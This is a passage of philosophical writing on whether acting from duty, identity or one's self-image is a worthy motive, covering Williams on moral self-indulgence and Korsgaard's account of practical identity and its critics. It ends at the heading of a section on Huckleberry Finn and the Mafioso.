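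This answers the charge that duty must be external to the person, but the patient would find less comfort in it. The dentist owes the same attention to everyone who sits in the chair, and Fix thinks we owe this basic respect to everyone. But the patient wanted a visit from someone particularly attached to her. Fix's argument also mainly shows that affection without respect is a defective kind of intimacy, whereas Smith may respect her without being fond of her.

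Stocker accepts that friends have duties to each other. But he thinks duty seems relevant between people who love each other mainly when their affection is wearing out. In a family that is getting on well, people help one another without needing to think of duty. When affection fails, a sense of duty can secure at least a minimum of what love normally provides. Stocker adds that, roughly, the more often one family member acts towards another from duty instead of love, the more love is lacking.

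This may be a fair measure of love, but it is a doubtful measure of how admirable someone is. Fix discusses Kant's example of a kind man who has lost his sympathy for others through grief, but who still helps someone because it is his duty. Suppose Smith's wife died last month. He feels nothing for the patient or anyone else, but he crosses town because he owes the patient a visit. It would be odd to admire him less than Jones, who enjoyed the trip, and the patient might value Smith's visit more once she knew his circumstances. Acting from duty alone looks less admirable if Smith is not grieving, has let her believe for years that they were close, and has never come to care about her.

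## Acting for one's image of oneself as generous or loyal

In medieval legend, the knight Tristan's love for Isolde sets him against his king. Williams (1976), in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, contrasts two men who might do the same thing and leave the world worse off. One acts out of his great love for Isolde, and the other acts because he has an image of himself as a great Tristan. Williams uses the contrast to show that people can have different motives for the same action. The second man resembles Brown, who visits his sick friend because he sees himself as a good friend.

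A man who loved Isolde and a man who wanted to be a great Tristan would not always do the same thing. If she had a fever and asked for some peace, the first would go home and worry, but the second might sing under her window all night.

### The man who refuses to shoot

Most of the essay concerns a grimmer case. Armed men invite someone to kill a prisoner and tell him that if he refuses, one of them will shoot that prisoner and several others. He finds the killing detestable and refuses. A utilitarian might accuse him of caring more about avoiding the killing himself than about the people who will now die. The charge, in a phrase Williams takes from Jonathan Glover, is that he has "a possessive attitude towards his own virtue". Williams calls this fault moral self-indulgence.

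People sometimes defend such a refusal by saying that nobody should expect killers to keep their word. Williams calls this kind of argument "a cop-out", and it would not help here. If the man shoots and the killers murder everyone else anyway, no more people die than would certainly have died if he had refused. So if only outcomes matter, any chance that the killers will keep their word is a reason to shoot. Williams accepts the utilitarian's account of the facts and asks what the charge of self-indulgence adds to the complaint that more people died.

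### A motive that turns back on oneself

He answers that the charge adds a claim about the man's motive. If "self-indulgent" only meant that someone had moral reasons for an act that produced a worse outcome, utilitarians would just be repeating their disapproval in harsher language. They want the charge to trouble people who are not utilitarians, so they have to point to a fault that those people would also recognise.

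Williams gives two examples to show that self-indulgence is different from ignoring the general welfare. In one, a man bravely does what he takes to be his duty and is killed in a project that does more harm than good. He may have been a fool, but it would be strange to call him self-indulgent, partly because he lost his life. In the other, a man abandons someone who depends on him, for the utilitarian reason that it serves the general welfare. He could still be self-indulgent, especially if he doesn't seem to care much about the people he says he is helping. We may then suspect that he cares about being a caring person instead.

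The man's motive is therefore reflexive, in that his image of himself as a virtuous utilitarian moves him more than the people do. Williams thinks any moral motive can go wrong in this way. A generous man can start acting out of concern for his own generosity, and a loyal man out of concern for his own loyalty. Even selfishness has a reflexive version, in which someone acts from a conception of himself as selfish. Williams says this is unlikely to be nicer than ordinary selfishness but may be "a bit grander".

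A utilitarian can also act for his image of himself. Utilitarianism counts the self as only one person among everybody, but that is a rule about whose welfare counts, and someone could apply it scrupulously while enjoying the picture of himself applying it. This considerably weakens the utilitarian's charge against the man who refuses to shoot. He may be admiring his clean hands, but a man who agreed to shoot might be admiring his own nerve. The charge applies to either man if he has that motive, and we can't use it to decide which of them was right.

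People can also do their duty for the sake of their self-image. A doctor might go out at night because he likes to think of himself as a man who does his duty. This doctor, who thinks "I am a dutiful man", is the proper counterpart of the doctor who thinks "being a doctor is who I am". It would be unfair to conclude that duty is the better motive by comparing the doctor who thinks "being a doctor is who I am" with one who thinks "I have a duty to go".

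The reflexive motive is flawed because it moves the person's concern from others to himself. Williams distinguishes this from merely diverted attention, a familiar problem with skills. A pianist who starts watching her fingers may play worse, but she still cares about the music. A self-indulgent person has stopped caring about others, or cares about them too little compared with himself, and Williams expects this to change what he does.

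Mr Casaubon in George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch* shows how far the change can go. Gabriele Taylor discusses him in one of the two papers that make up Taylor and Gaita's *Integrity* (1981). Casaubon sees himself as a devoted scholar. To protect this image, he avoids other scholars in his field and refuses to learn German, so he never finds out what others have already done. He even marries partly to have someone who will support the image. A man who cared about the scholarship would have learned German. Taylor presents Casaubon as a case of self-deception. His failing is not exactly a moral one, but like the would-be Tristan under the window, he works against the thing he believes he is devoted to.

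Thomas Hurka explains the fault differently in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001). On his theory, loving a good thing is itself good, but always less good than the thing loved. A friend's pleasure, for example, is better than my wish that she have it. The self-indulgent person cares more about the lesser good of his own virtue than about the greater good it aims at. This explains why his concern is out of proportion, but not why it matters that the virtue is his own. A mother who cared more about her son's generosity than about anyone's getting help would have her priorities wrong in the same way. But nobody would call her self-indulgent, so Williams's explanation fits that term better.

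### Asking what a generous man would do

Some thoughts about one's own character escape the charge. Williams imagines a man who asks himself what a generous man would do, and then does it. For example, someone who grew up in a very stingy family might be having dinner with a friend who has just lost her job. When the bill comes, he doesn't know what a generous person would do and has to think about it. He decides that a generous person would pay, so he pays the bill.

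This is an odd way to think, and Williams says it looks like a primitive stage of moral development. But he denies that it is self-indulgent, because the man isn't thinking well of himself. He has an ideal person's generosity in mind, and asks the question because he doubts that he has much of his own. He would be self-indulgent if he had stopped thinking about what his friend needed, was thinking mainly about expressing his own generous nature, and took his pleasure from that. He is "concerned with being generous" either way, and Williams warns that the phrase doesn't distinguish the two cases. It also covers someone who just wants to do the generous thing, as any generous person does.

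Simon Keller has a similar example, which Barry (2016) discusses in *Schizophrenia and the Virtues of Self-Effacement*. Arthur, Benjamin and Christine are spending a cold, wet night in a hut while a family outside struggles to put up a tent. Each decides to invite the family in. Arthur wants to help people in trouble, Benjamin wants to act as a generous person would, and Christine wants to act as a fully virtuous person would. Keller thinks Arthur is the most generous of the three, and Barry agrees. Hurka holds that acting primarily from concern for one's own virtue is self-indulgent, but Barry thinks this is unfair to Benjamin. Acting generously involves acting out of direct concern for others, so Benjamin cannot aim at it without seeing something worthwhile in such concern. If he insisted on helping whether or not the family wanted help, he would have misunderstood generosity, because a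 generous person notices when he is being a nuisance.

Barry seems right about Benjamin, who may be much like the man with the restaurant bill. But the argument doesn't clear everyone who aims at generosity. A person can admire concern for others as he might admire a good singing voice, and want it because it would be a fine thing to have. He could also understand that generous people step back when nobody wants their help, and do so himself, pleased with his own tact. He would still lack the concern itself, which no amount of understanding will supply.

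Suppose Christine gets to the door first and calls the family in before Benjamin has stood up. If he is glad that they are out of the rain, he cared about them, whatever he was telling himself about generous people. If he mainly feels that she has taken away his chance to help, he wanted something else. This test isn't perfect, since even Arthur might have liked to be the one who opened the door. Williams says it is not at all easy to tell how far each sort of motive is operating, in others or in oneself.

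### What a generous man has in mind

The restaurant case is odd because generous people don't usually think about generosity. Williams claims only that the premise "I am a generous man" is not the basic way a generous man's generosity shows in his deliberation, so the thought may still occur to him. He may also be fully able to describe generosity in others while never applying the word to himself, which Williams calls "intelligent innocence".

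In a footnote, Williams looks for a thought that would better characterize a generous person. "He needs help" doesn't quite work, since plenty of ungenerous people notice that someone needs help and do nothing. "I ought to help" isn't special to generous people either. Williams suggests starting from "I want to help", which has the advantage that a person can weigh it against other things he wants, such as an early night. Although this thought contains the word "I", the person wants to help and isn't thinking about his own generosity.

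If he doesn't think about his generosity, it must affect his thoughts in some other way. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, explains how by distinguishing deliberation that expresses a motivation from deliberation that refers to it. A person needs her eyes to see, but they don't appear in her visual field. Similarly, someone who cares about equality may think, "Every human being deserves equal consideration." This thought expresses her desire for equality without mentioning it. If she tried to support it by adding that she happens to desire equality, she would misunderstand her own belief, which is that people deserve equal consideration whatever she desires. Queloz says the addition would seem like one thought too many.

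Identification can likewise motivate the doctor without her thinking about it. Her thought "I am her doctor, I must go" can express that identification.

One complication is that some people identify with a virtue rather than with a duty or a relation to someone. If a man's identity property is being generous, then even on the first-order reading he reasons, "I am generous, so I should help." He doesn't add that generosity is part of who he is, but he is still thinking about his own disposition, which is what Williams objects to. So the first-order reading clearly avoids this objection only when the property directs his attention to something besides his own character, as in "I am her father", "I promised him" or "I have a duty to look after her".

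The other complication is that a bad motive can influence a person without appearing in his thoughts. Queloz observes that even the loftiest deliberation may express a desire for revenge. Presumably it can also express concern for one's self-image. A man might only ever think "she needs help", but have that thought about strangers with heavy suitcases and never about his wife when she is doing the washing-up. He isn't thinking about himself, but what he notices seems to depend on how well helping would suit his idea of himself.

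A man may also be aware of his generosity while helping but not be moved by the thought, like the philosopher who remembered Williams's sentence as he swam. Williams adds that the effect of such awareness may vary from virtue to virtue, and may even encourage people who are trying to be brave. Modesty is at the other extreme, since, as Queloz says, someone who acts modestly because of the thought of his own modesty shows false modesty.

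### Integrity and "not through me"

The man who refuses to shoot might say that he is standing by his integrity, which sounds very much like a concern with himself. Williams replies that integrity is not a motive at all. A generous person has a characteristic motive, which is to help. Courage and self-control provide no such motive, but they enable people to act on the motives they have. Integrity does neither of these things. To have it is to act from the dispositions and motives that are most deeply one's own, with enough courage and self-control to manage it. (Korsgaard gives integrity a larger part in explaining why obligations bind us.)

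This explains why integrity can look self-indulgent. If we treat it as a motive, we have to supply a thought to go with it, and that thought can only be about oneself. But a person who acts with integrity is thinking about whatever he cares about, perhaps the prisoners or a promise. For the same reason, Williams says, nobody can teach a child integrity directly. A parent can only help the child to genuinely care for something and to develop the strength of character to live accordingly.

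The refuser may also say that others will do evil in the world, but "not through me". Williams accepts that this thought is reflexive, since the refuser is aware of himself as refusing. But Williams thinks the words express no motive of their own, because anyone determined not to do the thing himself must have some further motive. He might fear that the killing would pollute him, in which case we may reasonably call him a coward. He might be too proud to let other people force him to act by arranging his choices, which would be a poor reason when innocent lives depend on what he does. Or he might have his own strong objections to killing and refuse to let anyone threaten him out of them.

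The same could be true of "being a doctor is who I am". Even if the doctor thinks this while she looks for her car keys, she may only be noticing how settled the matter is for her, and the patient could still be the reason it is settled.

Taylor suggests a test of whether someone's real concern is to avoid doing wrong himself. She uses an earlier example of Williams's, in which a traveller, Jim, comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty innocent captives. The soldiers' captain offers to release nineteen if Jim will shoot one. If Jim were committed only to not killing anyone himself, Taylor says, he might solve his problem by persuading a friend to fire the shot. That would be disgraceful, so if Jim is decent, he must be committed to something more like the sanctity of life. But then he fails his commitment to some extent whatever he does, and she sees no reason to think he would lose his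 integrity by shooting. She contrasts him with George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare but can find work only in research for it. She thinks George could hardly take the job without it affecting the rest of his life, including what he could honestly teach his children.

The test works well against a man who only wants clean hands. But Jim might have a third kind of commitment, to a duty not to kill, which would also forbid him to recruit a friend as the killer. Like the doctor, he can't state his duty without mentioning himself, but he could accept it because of what killing does to the person killed.

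### Identity thoughts with and without self-esteem

On Williams's account, a morally self-indulgent person has too high an opinion of himself and thinks too little about others. These faults usually occur together, as they do in the would-be Tristan, but a person can have one without the other.

A nurse at the end of a long shift thinks, "I'm someone who forgets things when I'm tired", and checks the chart again. Her thought is about herself, but it contains no self-esteem and leads her to do what the patient needs. A more difficult case is a man who visits his bad-tempered father every evening to look after him because, he thinks, "being his son is who I am". He isn't proud of being this man's son, and would have preferred another father and a quieter life. It would be cruel to call him self-indulgent. Yet if his father's needs are no longer among his reasons, the father has the same complaint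 that the patient had against Brown, since the son visits because of a fact about himself.

So a higher-order thought about one's own identity, such as the thought of oneself as generous or loyal, need not involve self-esteem, and it can still be the wrong thing to act on when it doesn't. The charge of self-indulgence applies to only some of these thoughts. The broader charge of misdirected concern applies to more of them, but only when the person's thought about himself has replaced a thought about someone else.

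Self-esteem can also be harmless. A midwife who drives home after a difficult birth thinking that she is good at her job deserves to think so, and the thought came only after the baby was safe. Barry makes a similar point about Arthur, who could say afterwards that it would have been really unkind to leave the family outside. That would show some concern about his own conduct, but it wouldn't cast doubt on why he opened the door. Williams even allows that people may need some self-esteem of this kind to acquire and keep good motives, though he leaves it to psychology to determine how far this is true.

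Williams also treats how much a person sacrifices as evidence about his motive. Someone can suffer a great deal while admiring his own virtue, but Williams thinks the suffering makes such self-admiration less likely. This is a reasonable rough guide, though it would be less useful for judging a man who sees himself as a martyr.

### Being committed to staying committed

A person who is committed to a project wants it to succeed. He may also want to remain someone who is devoted to it. These two desires usually lead him to do the same things. A woman who has run a village choir for twenty years will book the hall and chase up the singers whether she cares about the choir or about being the person who keeps it going.

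Commitment to a person or project conflicts with commitment to being devoted to it when the person or project would do better if one cared less. Imagine a father whose anxious devotion is making his grown son miserable. If he is committed to his son, he has a reason to take up sailing in the hope that it will make him worry less. If he is committed to being a devoted father, he has a reason to refuse, because he would lose something he values in himself. He may think of this refusal as loyalty, but it is not loyalty to his son, who would be better off if he worried less.

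Taylor argues that a commitment to keeping oneself intact would be empty on its own, because it requires a person to preserve his commitments without supplying any, much like an ambition to fulfil all one's ambitions. She adds that it would be cut off from the things he cares about. She therefore thinks a self-indulgent man, who acts to keep his self intact, can hardly be acting with integrity.

Frankfurt's view that caring involves a commitment to one's own desires may not imply that everyone is self-indulgent in this way. Golden, in *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously*, quotes Frankfurt's explanation that people who care about a goal want to go on wanting it at least until they reach it, and take steps to refresh the desire if it fades. This suggests that the commitment to the desire can serve the goal. A woman campaigning for a safe crossing outside a school may force herself to go to another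 meeting because she feels her interest flagging and the children still have to cross the road. If the council builds the crossing and she is disappointed to have nothing left to campaign for, she may have cared more than she realised about being a campaigner.

A person can also have good reason to follow a commitment simply because it is deep. Clea Rees and Jonathan Webber defend an account of integrity on which deep commitments can store a person's earlier reasoning. Someone who has often considered whether to tell the truth, and nearly always concluded that she should, ends up with a strong commitment to honesty. If she has two minutes to answer an awkward question, she may sensibly trust that commitment over an excuse for lying that has just occurred to her. She is relying on something about herself, but much as she might rely on careful notes she made last year. On this account, she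 must also be willing to give up the commitment if she finds good enough reason to think it mistaken. That will be harder if she values it mainly as part of her picture of herself.

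## Keeping an obligation because one could not live with oneself otherwise

People who refuse to do something wrong often explain that they couldn't live with themselves if they did it. Although the remark is about the speaker, few listeners would accuse her of vanity. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, calls the remark "astonishing but familiar" and treats it as a clue to the nature of obligation. It seems to involve two selves, the speaker and the one she "must live with and so must not fail".

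Korsgaard published a longer version of these lectures as a book in 1996, with commentaries by other philosophers and her replies. She asks what justifies the claims that morality makes on us, which she calls the normative question. The question becomes urgent when a duty is very hard to keep. Bernard Mandeville suggested in the eighteenth century that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. This might explain how moral practices arose, but anyone who believed it would have little reason to give up her heart's desire for a duty. Korsgaard wants an answer that a person could believe and still keep the duty.

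### From reflection to obligation

Moland (2008), in *Commitments of a Divided Self*, illustrates Korsgaard's answer with a teacher who wants to fail a student because the student annoys her. Korsgaard thinks an animal just acts on its desires, whereas the teacher can notice that she wants to fail the student and then has to decide whether this desire is a reason to do it. For Korsgaard, a desire is a reason if it withstands such scrutiny.

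The teacher needs a principle to judge the desire by. She would not be free if something outside her will imposed that principle, so Kant concluded that the will must give itself a law. Under his categorical imperative, she may act only on a maxim, or principle of action, that she could will to be a law. Korsgaard points out that this does not settle how much the law has to cover. Someone whose law was to act on the desire of the moment would fail the student. An egoist, whose law would cover the interests of her whole life, might hold back for fear of a complaint. Korsgaard uses "moral law" only for a law that covers every rational being. A person who follows it acts only on principles that all of them could accept as terms for living together.

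A person adopts some of these laws rather than others because of her practical identity, which concerns how she values herself and not what she is as a matter of scientific fact. Most people have a jumble of practical identities. The teacher might value herself as a teacher, a friend and a member of her church. Korsgaard writes that a person's reasons express her identity and that her obligations "spring from what that identity forbids". As Moland explains the example, part of being a teacher is grading impartially. The teacher therefore has an obligation not to fail the student out of irritation.

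Korsgaard says that a person who violates the conceptions of herself that matter most to her can no longer think of herself under the description that made her life seem worth living. She is then "for all practical purposes dead or worse than dead". In the 1996 book, as Moland quotes it, Korsgaard extends this to all obligations, describing each as "a reaction against a threat of a loss of identity".

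This would be implausible if it meant that anyone who breaks an obligation immediately loses her identity. Downing recounts on a philosophy blog an objection by G. A. Cohen, who might be annoyed with himself after doing something selfish and think how typical of him it was. The selfish act seems to belong to his identity rather than threaten it. But being selfish is a practical identity of his only if he values himself as a selfish person, and his annoyance suggests that he doesn't. Korsgaard also distinguishes authority from power. The teacher might conclude that she ought to grade fairly and then fail the student anyway. Her conclusion had no power over her when she acted, but she recognises its authority if she later feels guilty. According to a passage that Moland quotes from the book, only someone who fails in all her roles and lives at random can no longer see herself as having any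 reason to act.

The teacher could stop thinking of herself as a teacher, and she could give up her other particular identities in the same way. She would still need some identity, because she is a reflective animal who cannot act without reasons. In the passages Moland quotes, Korsgaard argues that this need comes from being human, and that a person's particular identities matter partly because her humanity requires them. Someone who values herself as a teacher must therefore also value herself as a human being. Korsgaard hopes to show in this way that people have some obligations whatever their other roles. A teacher who no longer thinks of herself as one, but has a last pile of essays to mark, would then still owe the student a fair grade.

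### What moves the teacher

Suppose the teacher gives the essay the B it deserves. She might do so because of how she would see herself if she treated the student unfairly. Her identity is then her motive, and her reasoning is higher-order, like that of the doctor who goes out because being a doctor is who she is. Alternatively, she might think only that the essay is worth a B and that it is her job to say so. Her identity is then a background condition. It explains why fairness to the student counts as a reason for her at all, and why her thought about the grade settles the matter for her when it might not for someone who marks essays only for the money.

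Korsgaard's language often suggests that identity is the motive. She says that an obligation is unconditional when breaking it would cost a fundamental part of one's identity and one "would rather be dead", and most people would be motivated to avoid a condition worse than death. Her examples from ordinary speech also suggest that identity is the motive. A century ago, one European could urge another to behave decently by telling him to act like a Christian, and people still try to make boys brave by telling them to be men. These speakers hope that the thought of an identity will get someone to act.

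But another of her examples is "A psychiatrist doesn't violate the confidence of her patients." A psychiatrist who keeps quiet for this reason may be thinking about her job and her patients, and not at all about what psychiatry means to her.

Korsgaard's account of maxims also fits the idea that identity is an explanation. She thinks an action's goodness depends on its maxim, which consists of an act and the end for which the person does it. In an example from Plato, someone has borrowed a weapon from a man who has since gone mad. The borrower's maxim is good if he refuses to return the weapon because the owner has gone mad, and bad if he refuses because he wants to keep it. The good maxim includes the weapon and the owner's madness, but not the kind of person the borrower takes himself to be. The teacher's maxim could similarly be to give the essay a B because it is worth a B.

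Korsgaard also uses her own students as an example. Her department can require them to take a logic course, partly because it can refuse them a degree if they don't. A student might take the course because she sees that logic is useful, because she is afraid of losing her degree, or simply because the course is required. Korsgaard thinks this last motive is perfectly appropriate. The student need not be acting out of fear, "as it were cringingly", even though the department could not require anything of her without the power to withhold the degree.

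The example illustrates Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf's view that obligations require a lawgiver who can punish disobedience. Korsgaard later says they were right, except that the lawgiver is each person's own mind, and we punish ourselves with guilt and remorse. If losing her identity is like losing the degree, that loss could help explain why the teacher has an obligation without being what worries her. She would give the B because she owes it to the student.

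This seems the better interpretation, but the passage about being worse than dead gives readers some reason to accept the other one.

### Accepting death rather than betraying others

Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a commentary in Korsgaard's book, agrees with her that our ability to step back from our desires raises the normative problem, and asks how a person who has stepped back determines what her reasons are. He considers someone who accepts death rather than betray several other people to killers. This man might well say that he couldn't live with himself if he saved his life that way. But Nagel thinks that explaining the man's reasons by his conception of himself reverses the order of explanation and demeans his motive. In Nagel's view, the man couldn't live with himself because he already sees a decisive reason not to betray these people.

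The complaint that this gets things backwards seems right about most uses of the phrase "I couldn't live with myself." If someone said he couldn't live with himself if he wore brown shoes, we would be puzzled until he explained what was wrong with brown shoes. We assume the act must be bad in some way besides its effect on his opinion of himself.

But sometimes a person's self-conception does come first. David Sussman, in a chapter of Himmelmann and Louden's *Why Be Moral?* (2015), discusses Sophocles's Ajax. Enraged by a slight, Ajax sets out to massacre his comrades, but the goddess Athena deludes him and he slaughters some sheep and their harmless shepherds instead. Having made himself a laughing stock, he kills himself. Sussman quotes Williams's comment that Ajax, being what he is, "could not live as the man who had done these things". Ajax cannot live with himself because of his idea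 of himself as a great warrior, which has little to do with the dead shepherds. If the man who refuses to betray others were like Ajax, his self-conception would explain his refusal, and we would admire him less for it.

To see whether he is like Ajax, suppose the killers offer him a drug that would make him forget the betrayal. If he only dreaded the guilt, he would have good reason to accept. Most people who were prepared to die for the others would think the drug made no difference. Korsgaard could agree, because the drug wouldn't save his identity if he had still betrayed them.

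His refusal of the drug therefore rules out fear of guilt as his motive, but he might still be acting from a wish to be loyal. We could rule that out only if the killers offered him a humiliating way to save the others, such as kneeling in the square and begging to join their side. A man who cared about the others would kneel, whereas one who mainly wanted to be someone who never gives in might refuse, even though they would all die.

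One of Nagel's two complaints can be right even if the other is wrong. A philosopher could have the wrong theory of why the man's reasons are reasons, and this would not make the man's motive less admirable, since he may never have heard of the theory. His motive is less admirable only if he acts for the sake of his self-conception.

### One identity too many

Moland argues that Korsgaard's theory does have implications for people's motives. She accepts that the theory is meant to help the husband whose wife is drowning. If being her husband is part of his practical identity, he can save her because she is his wife, without looking for a principle that permits it. But Moland thinks that if every obligation is a reaction against a threatened loss of identity, he ultimately saves her to keep himself from disintegrating. Perhaps he couldn't live with himself otherwise, she says, "but is that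 why he saves her?" She concludes that this motive is no improvement on impartial duty, because it is a form of self-preservation.

Moland also thinks Korsgaard's theory exaggerates how much is usually at stake. One of her examples is a daughter who considers putting her parents in a poor nursing home to save money for glamorous holidays. On Korsgaard's account, the daughter would see that this would damage her sense of herself as a daughter. But people often keep their commitments out of habit, or because they enjoy it. The daughter might reject the nursing home because she likes her parents and knows how her father feels about overcooked vegetables. Moland doubts that Korsgaard would deny this, but thinks she is committed to saying that the threat of disintegration is always present, at least subconsciously.

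An obligation could be a reaction to a threat to one's identity without the threat being what one thinks about, even subconsciously. Thirst is a reaction to a threatened loss of water, and someone who never drank would die, but a man who comes in from the garden pours himself a glass of water because he wants the water, not because he is trying to stay alive. Likewise, the husband would want to save his wife, and the connection with his identity would explain why he wants it so much. Moland's criticism would apply to a husband who was trying to save himself, but Korsgaard does not have to say that all husbands are like that.

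Moland's further argument would apply even if the husband thought only of his wife. In the passages Moland quotes, Korsgaard says that our particular identities are important partly because we need them. The wife might not like to hear that her husband's efforts to save her matter because he needs an identity. Moland suggests that the wife might call this "one identity too many" rather than one reason too many.

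Frankfurt also thinks that people need the things they love. As Moland explains, he holds that a person without final ends, which are things that matter to her in themselves, has nothing important to do, and boredom threatens her "psychic survival". The husband's love for his wife therefore helps to keep him going. But Moland thinks Frankfurt gives the wife less to complain about, because he says what we love is not up to us. The husband did not choose to love her in order to have a self, and she could be useful to him as a final end only because she matters to him in herself.

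The contrast may depend less on choice than Moland suggests. A couple who adopt a child choose to become her parents, perhaps partly because the house feels empty. They can still come to love her for her own sake, and if she later learns about the empty house, she need not feel used. So Korsgaard could borrow Frankfurt's point. The teacher may need to value herself as something, but she can't value herself as a good teacher while regarding her students as a means to that, because good teachers care whether their students learn.

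Moland also questions whom the teacher would be failing. Korsgaard describes a thinking self that governs and an acting self that accepts its right to govern. Moland argues that if the acting self can try to live up to a standard, it must be able to reflect, so it seems to need a thinking self of its own, and so on without end. And if the thinking self stands apart from all the teacher's commitments, it is hard to see why it should be more truly her than the life she leads. Korsgaard says, however, that deliberating only feels as if there were something over and above one's desires, and that this feeling proves nothing about a metaphysical self. The two selves may then be just a vivid way of describing one woman who doesn't want to do something she would condemn. But then "because I would have to live with myself" doesn't explain why she would condemn it.

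### Giving to help the starving

Korsgaard's later book *Self-Constitution* (2009) puts even more weight on the self. It presents acting on principle as the way a person makes herself into a unified agent instead of a heap of impulses. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, asks whether action understood this way will "always be illegitimately self-regarding". On the common-sense view, a person should give to famine relief to help the starving. Korsgaard's answer seems to be that she should give as part of her self-constitution, which would be a strange motive for a donor to have.

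Chappell offers Korsgaard the reply that both answers are always involved, because one describes the form of the action and the other its substance. Similarly, someone who asks for the salt has to put her words together in a way that makes them a request, and a grammarian could explain how she does it, but she speaks because she wants the salt, not in order to be grammatical. In the same way, the donor gives to help the starving, and she does so on a principle that she could will as a law. Acting on such principles makes her an agent and not just a place where impulses happen.

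Carlsmith, in *Choice and Practical Identity in Korsgaard’s Ethics*, finds the same distinction in Korsgaard's book. An artist's identity as an artist gives painting its value for her, but she does not normally paint in order to be or remain an artist. If she did, we might wonder how much she liked painting. On this view, practical identity explains a reason without being the end of the action.

*Self-Constitution* even describes people who do make their own identity the end. Korsgaard follows Plato in comparing ways a soul can govern itself, and one of her types is the honour-lover, who wants above all to be recognisably fine or noble. Sussman explains why she considers this type defective. Sometimes the right thing to do is to retreat in battle or hand a friend over to the authorities, and an honour-lover who cares about both being and looking noble can't see how to do it. So Korsgaard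 can criticise the would-be Tristan and the man who won't kneel in the square from within her own theory.

She compares the honour-lover with a person governed by reason, whose principles would hold in any situation. On Sussman's reading, this person is committed above all to sustaining her own unity as an agent. If that were her purpose in helping the starving, she would be no better than the honour-lover, since she too would be looking after herself, though a more abstract self. Chappell's reply depends on this person's unity being the form of her action, not its purpose.

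Chappell discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit that suggests how Korsgaard might distinguish the two. A young Russian nobleman, who is a socialist, expects to inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants, but he foresees that he will be conservative by then. So he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, makes her promise never to revoke it, and tells her to regard him as dead if he loses his ideals. He seems to be protecting his identity as a socialist from his older self.

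Korsgaard asks why he can't hold himself to the plan if his wife can. As Chappell explains her view, he should consider the content of his future attitudes and decide whether they are justified, rather than just predict them as if they were someone else's. To do that, he has to think about land and peasants. He can't find out which self is really his by examining himself, though he may begin with that question.

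### Reasons that people share

The teacher's reasons could still be too private. Even if she thinks only of the student, the student's claim may seem to count only if her own identity makes it count. Korsgaard answers that since we can obligate ourselves, other people can obligate us too. In her example, a stranger you are tormenting asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You can't hear this as mere noise. If someone tormented you, you would object and think your objection gave him a reason to stop. Once you see that the stranger is a person as you are, his objection gives you a reason to stop.

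Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, discusses Stephen Darwall's related idea that someone who makes a demand on another person, and expects him to take it as a reason, assumes that they share a point of view from which both can see that it is one. A student who complains that she got an F for being annoying expects the teacher to see, as any teacher should, that this is no basis for the grade, rather than just reporting that she would have liked a better one.

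People can share reasons in this sense without sharing each other's projects. In *An Explanation of the Essential Publicity of Practical Reasons*, Ayars gives the example of someone whose project is to climb Kilimanjaro. It would be odd if everyone else had as much reason as the climber to promote the climb. Ayars counts Korsgaard among those who defend the more moderate claim that the force of a reason is always shared, without holding that one person's reason to do something is always a reason for others to promote it. So the student's father doesn't have to help with the marking, but he can recognise that the teacher has a reason to mark fairly.

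If Korsgaard is right that reasons are shared, the teacher's reason comes from the student as much as from her own idea of herself. The husband and wife may share reasons even more closely. In a footnote to the lectures, Korsgaard says that friends and married couples can unite their wills, and that the united will sometimes has authority over what each of them does. The self that the husband must not fail might then include his wife. She could hardly complain that he was thinking about himself, since he was thinking about them both, but she might still prefer that he swim to her before thinking about either of them.

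Philosophers have doubted that Korsgaard's argument can establish as much as it needs to. She argues that each of us must value our own humanity, and that we must therefore value the humanity of others. Baehr (2003), in *Korsgaard on the Foundations of Moral Obligation*, concludes that we must value our own humanity only in a sense too weak to support a robust account of moral obligation. A person might have to value her own capacity to act for reasons, much as she values her eyesight, but it would not follow that she must care about anyone else's.

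Sussman's worry is almost the opposite of the complaint that the theory is self-absorbed. He suspects that someone who acted only on principles she could accept in any circumstances would have no character left that she could recognise as her own. He prefers Williams's view that integrity depends partly on there being things a person could not recognise herself choosing. This is another way to understand the man who says he couldn't live with himself if he betrayed the others. He may be saying that he can't do it rather than predicting how he would feel afterwards.

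### When the teacher asks why

Using identity to explain why something counts as a reason for a person, rather than treating it as her motive, answers the charge that Korsgaard makes everyone's motives self-regarding. The teacher can give the essay a B because it is worth a B, without thinking about Korsgaard's theory of why this counts as a reason for her. Her motive is just as good if the theory is false.

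It does not answer the complaint that the view gets the order of explanation backwards. Carlsmith considers the view that a person's own choice makes her identity important, but objects that a social worker chooses her work because she thinks helping the poor is valuable, and doesn't see that value as a product of her choice. A businessman who meets her and wonders whether he should value what she values can't settle the question by consulting his existing identity, since he has begun to doubt it. Presumably he should find out more about the poor and about what he has been doing with his money.

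Korsgaard could reply that even if the poor are worth helping, we have to explain why this has any hold on the social worker. Her identity might well explain that. It explains why she is at her desk at seven in the evening when other people, who also know about the poor, have gone home. But this explains what moves her, and it is compatible with Nagel's view that the people she helps gave her a reason in the first place.

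Korsgaard's own account of the normative question also makes it difficult to leave identity in the background. She objected that a person's commitment to morality would not survive her believing Mandeville, so she can't be satisfied with an explanation that works only as long as nobody thinks about it. She also says that the question arises "in the heat of action". Suppose the head of the school dislikes the student's family and hints that the teacher will lose her job unless she fails the student. The teacher asks herself why she should ruin her career over one essay. If she answers that she would otherwise lose her identity as a teacher, and acts on that answer, then her identity has become her motive after all, just when keeping the obligation requires the greatest sacrifice.

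The teacher might instead answer that the student has done the work and has a right to an honest grade. This answer is better because it explains what would be wrong with giving the F. Korsgaard can accept it too, if the student's claim is a reason that teacher and student share. But as the claim explains more by itself, the teacher's identity has less to explain, perhaps only why she heeds the claim when the head would like her not to.

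If she tells her husband that evening that she couldn't live with herself if she failed the girl, he might ask what she couldn't live with. She might say that she has always thought of herself as someone nobody could push around, or that the girl stayed up half the night over that essay and it was good.

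## Huckleberry Finn, the Mafioso and acting for the right reasons

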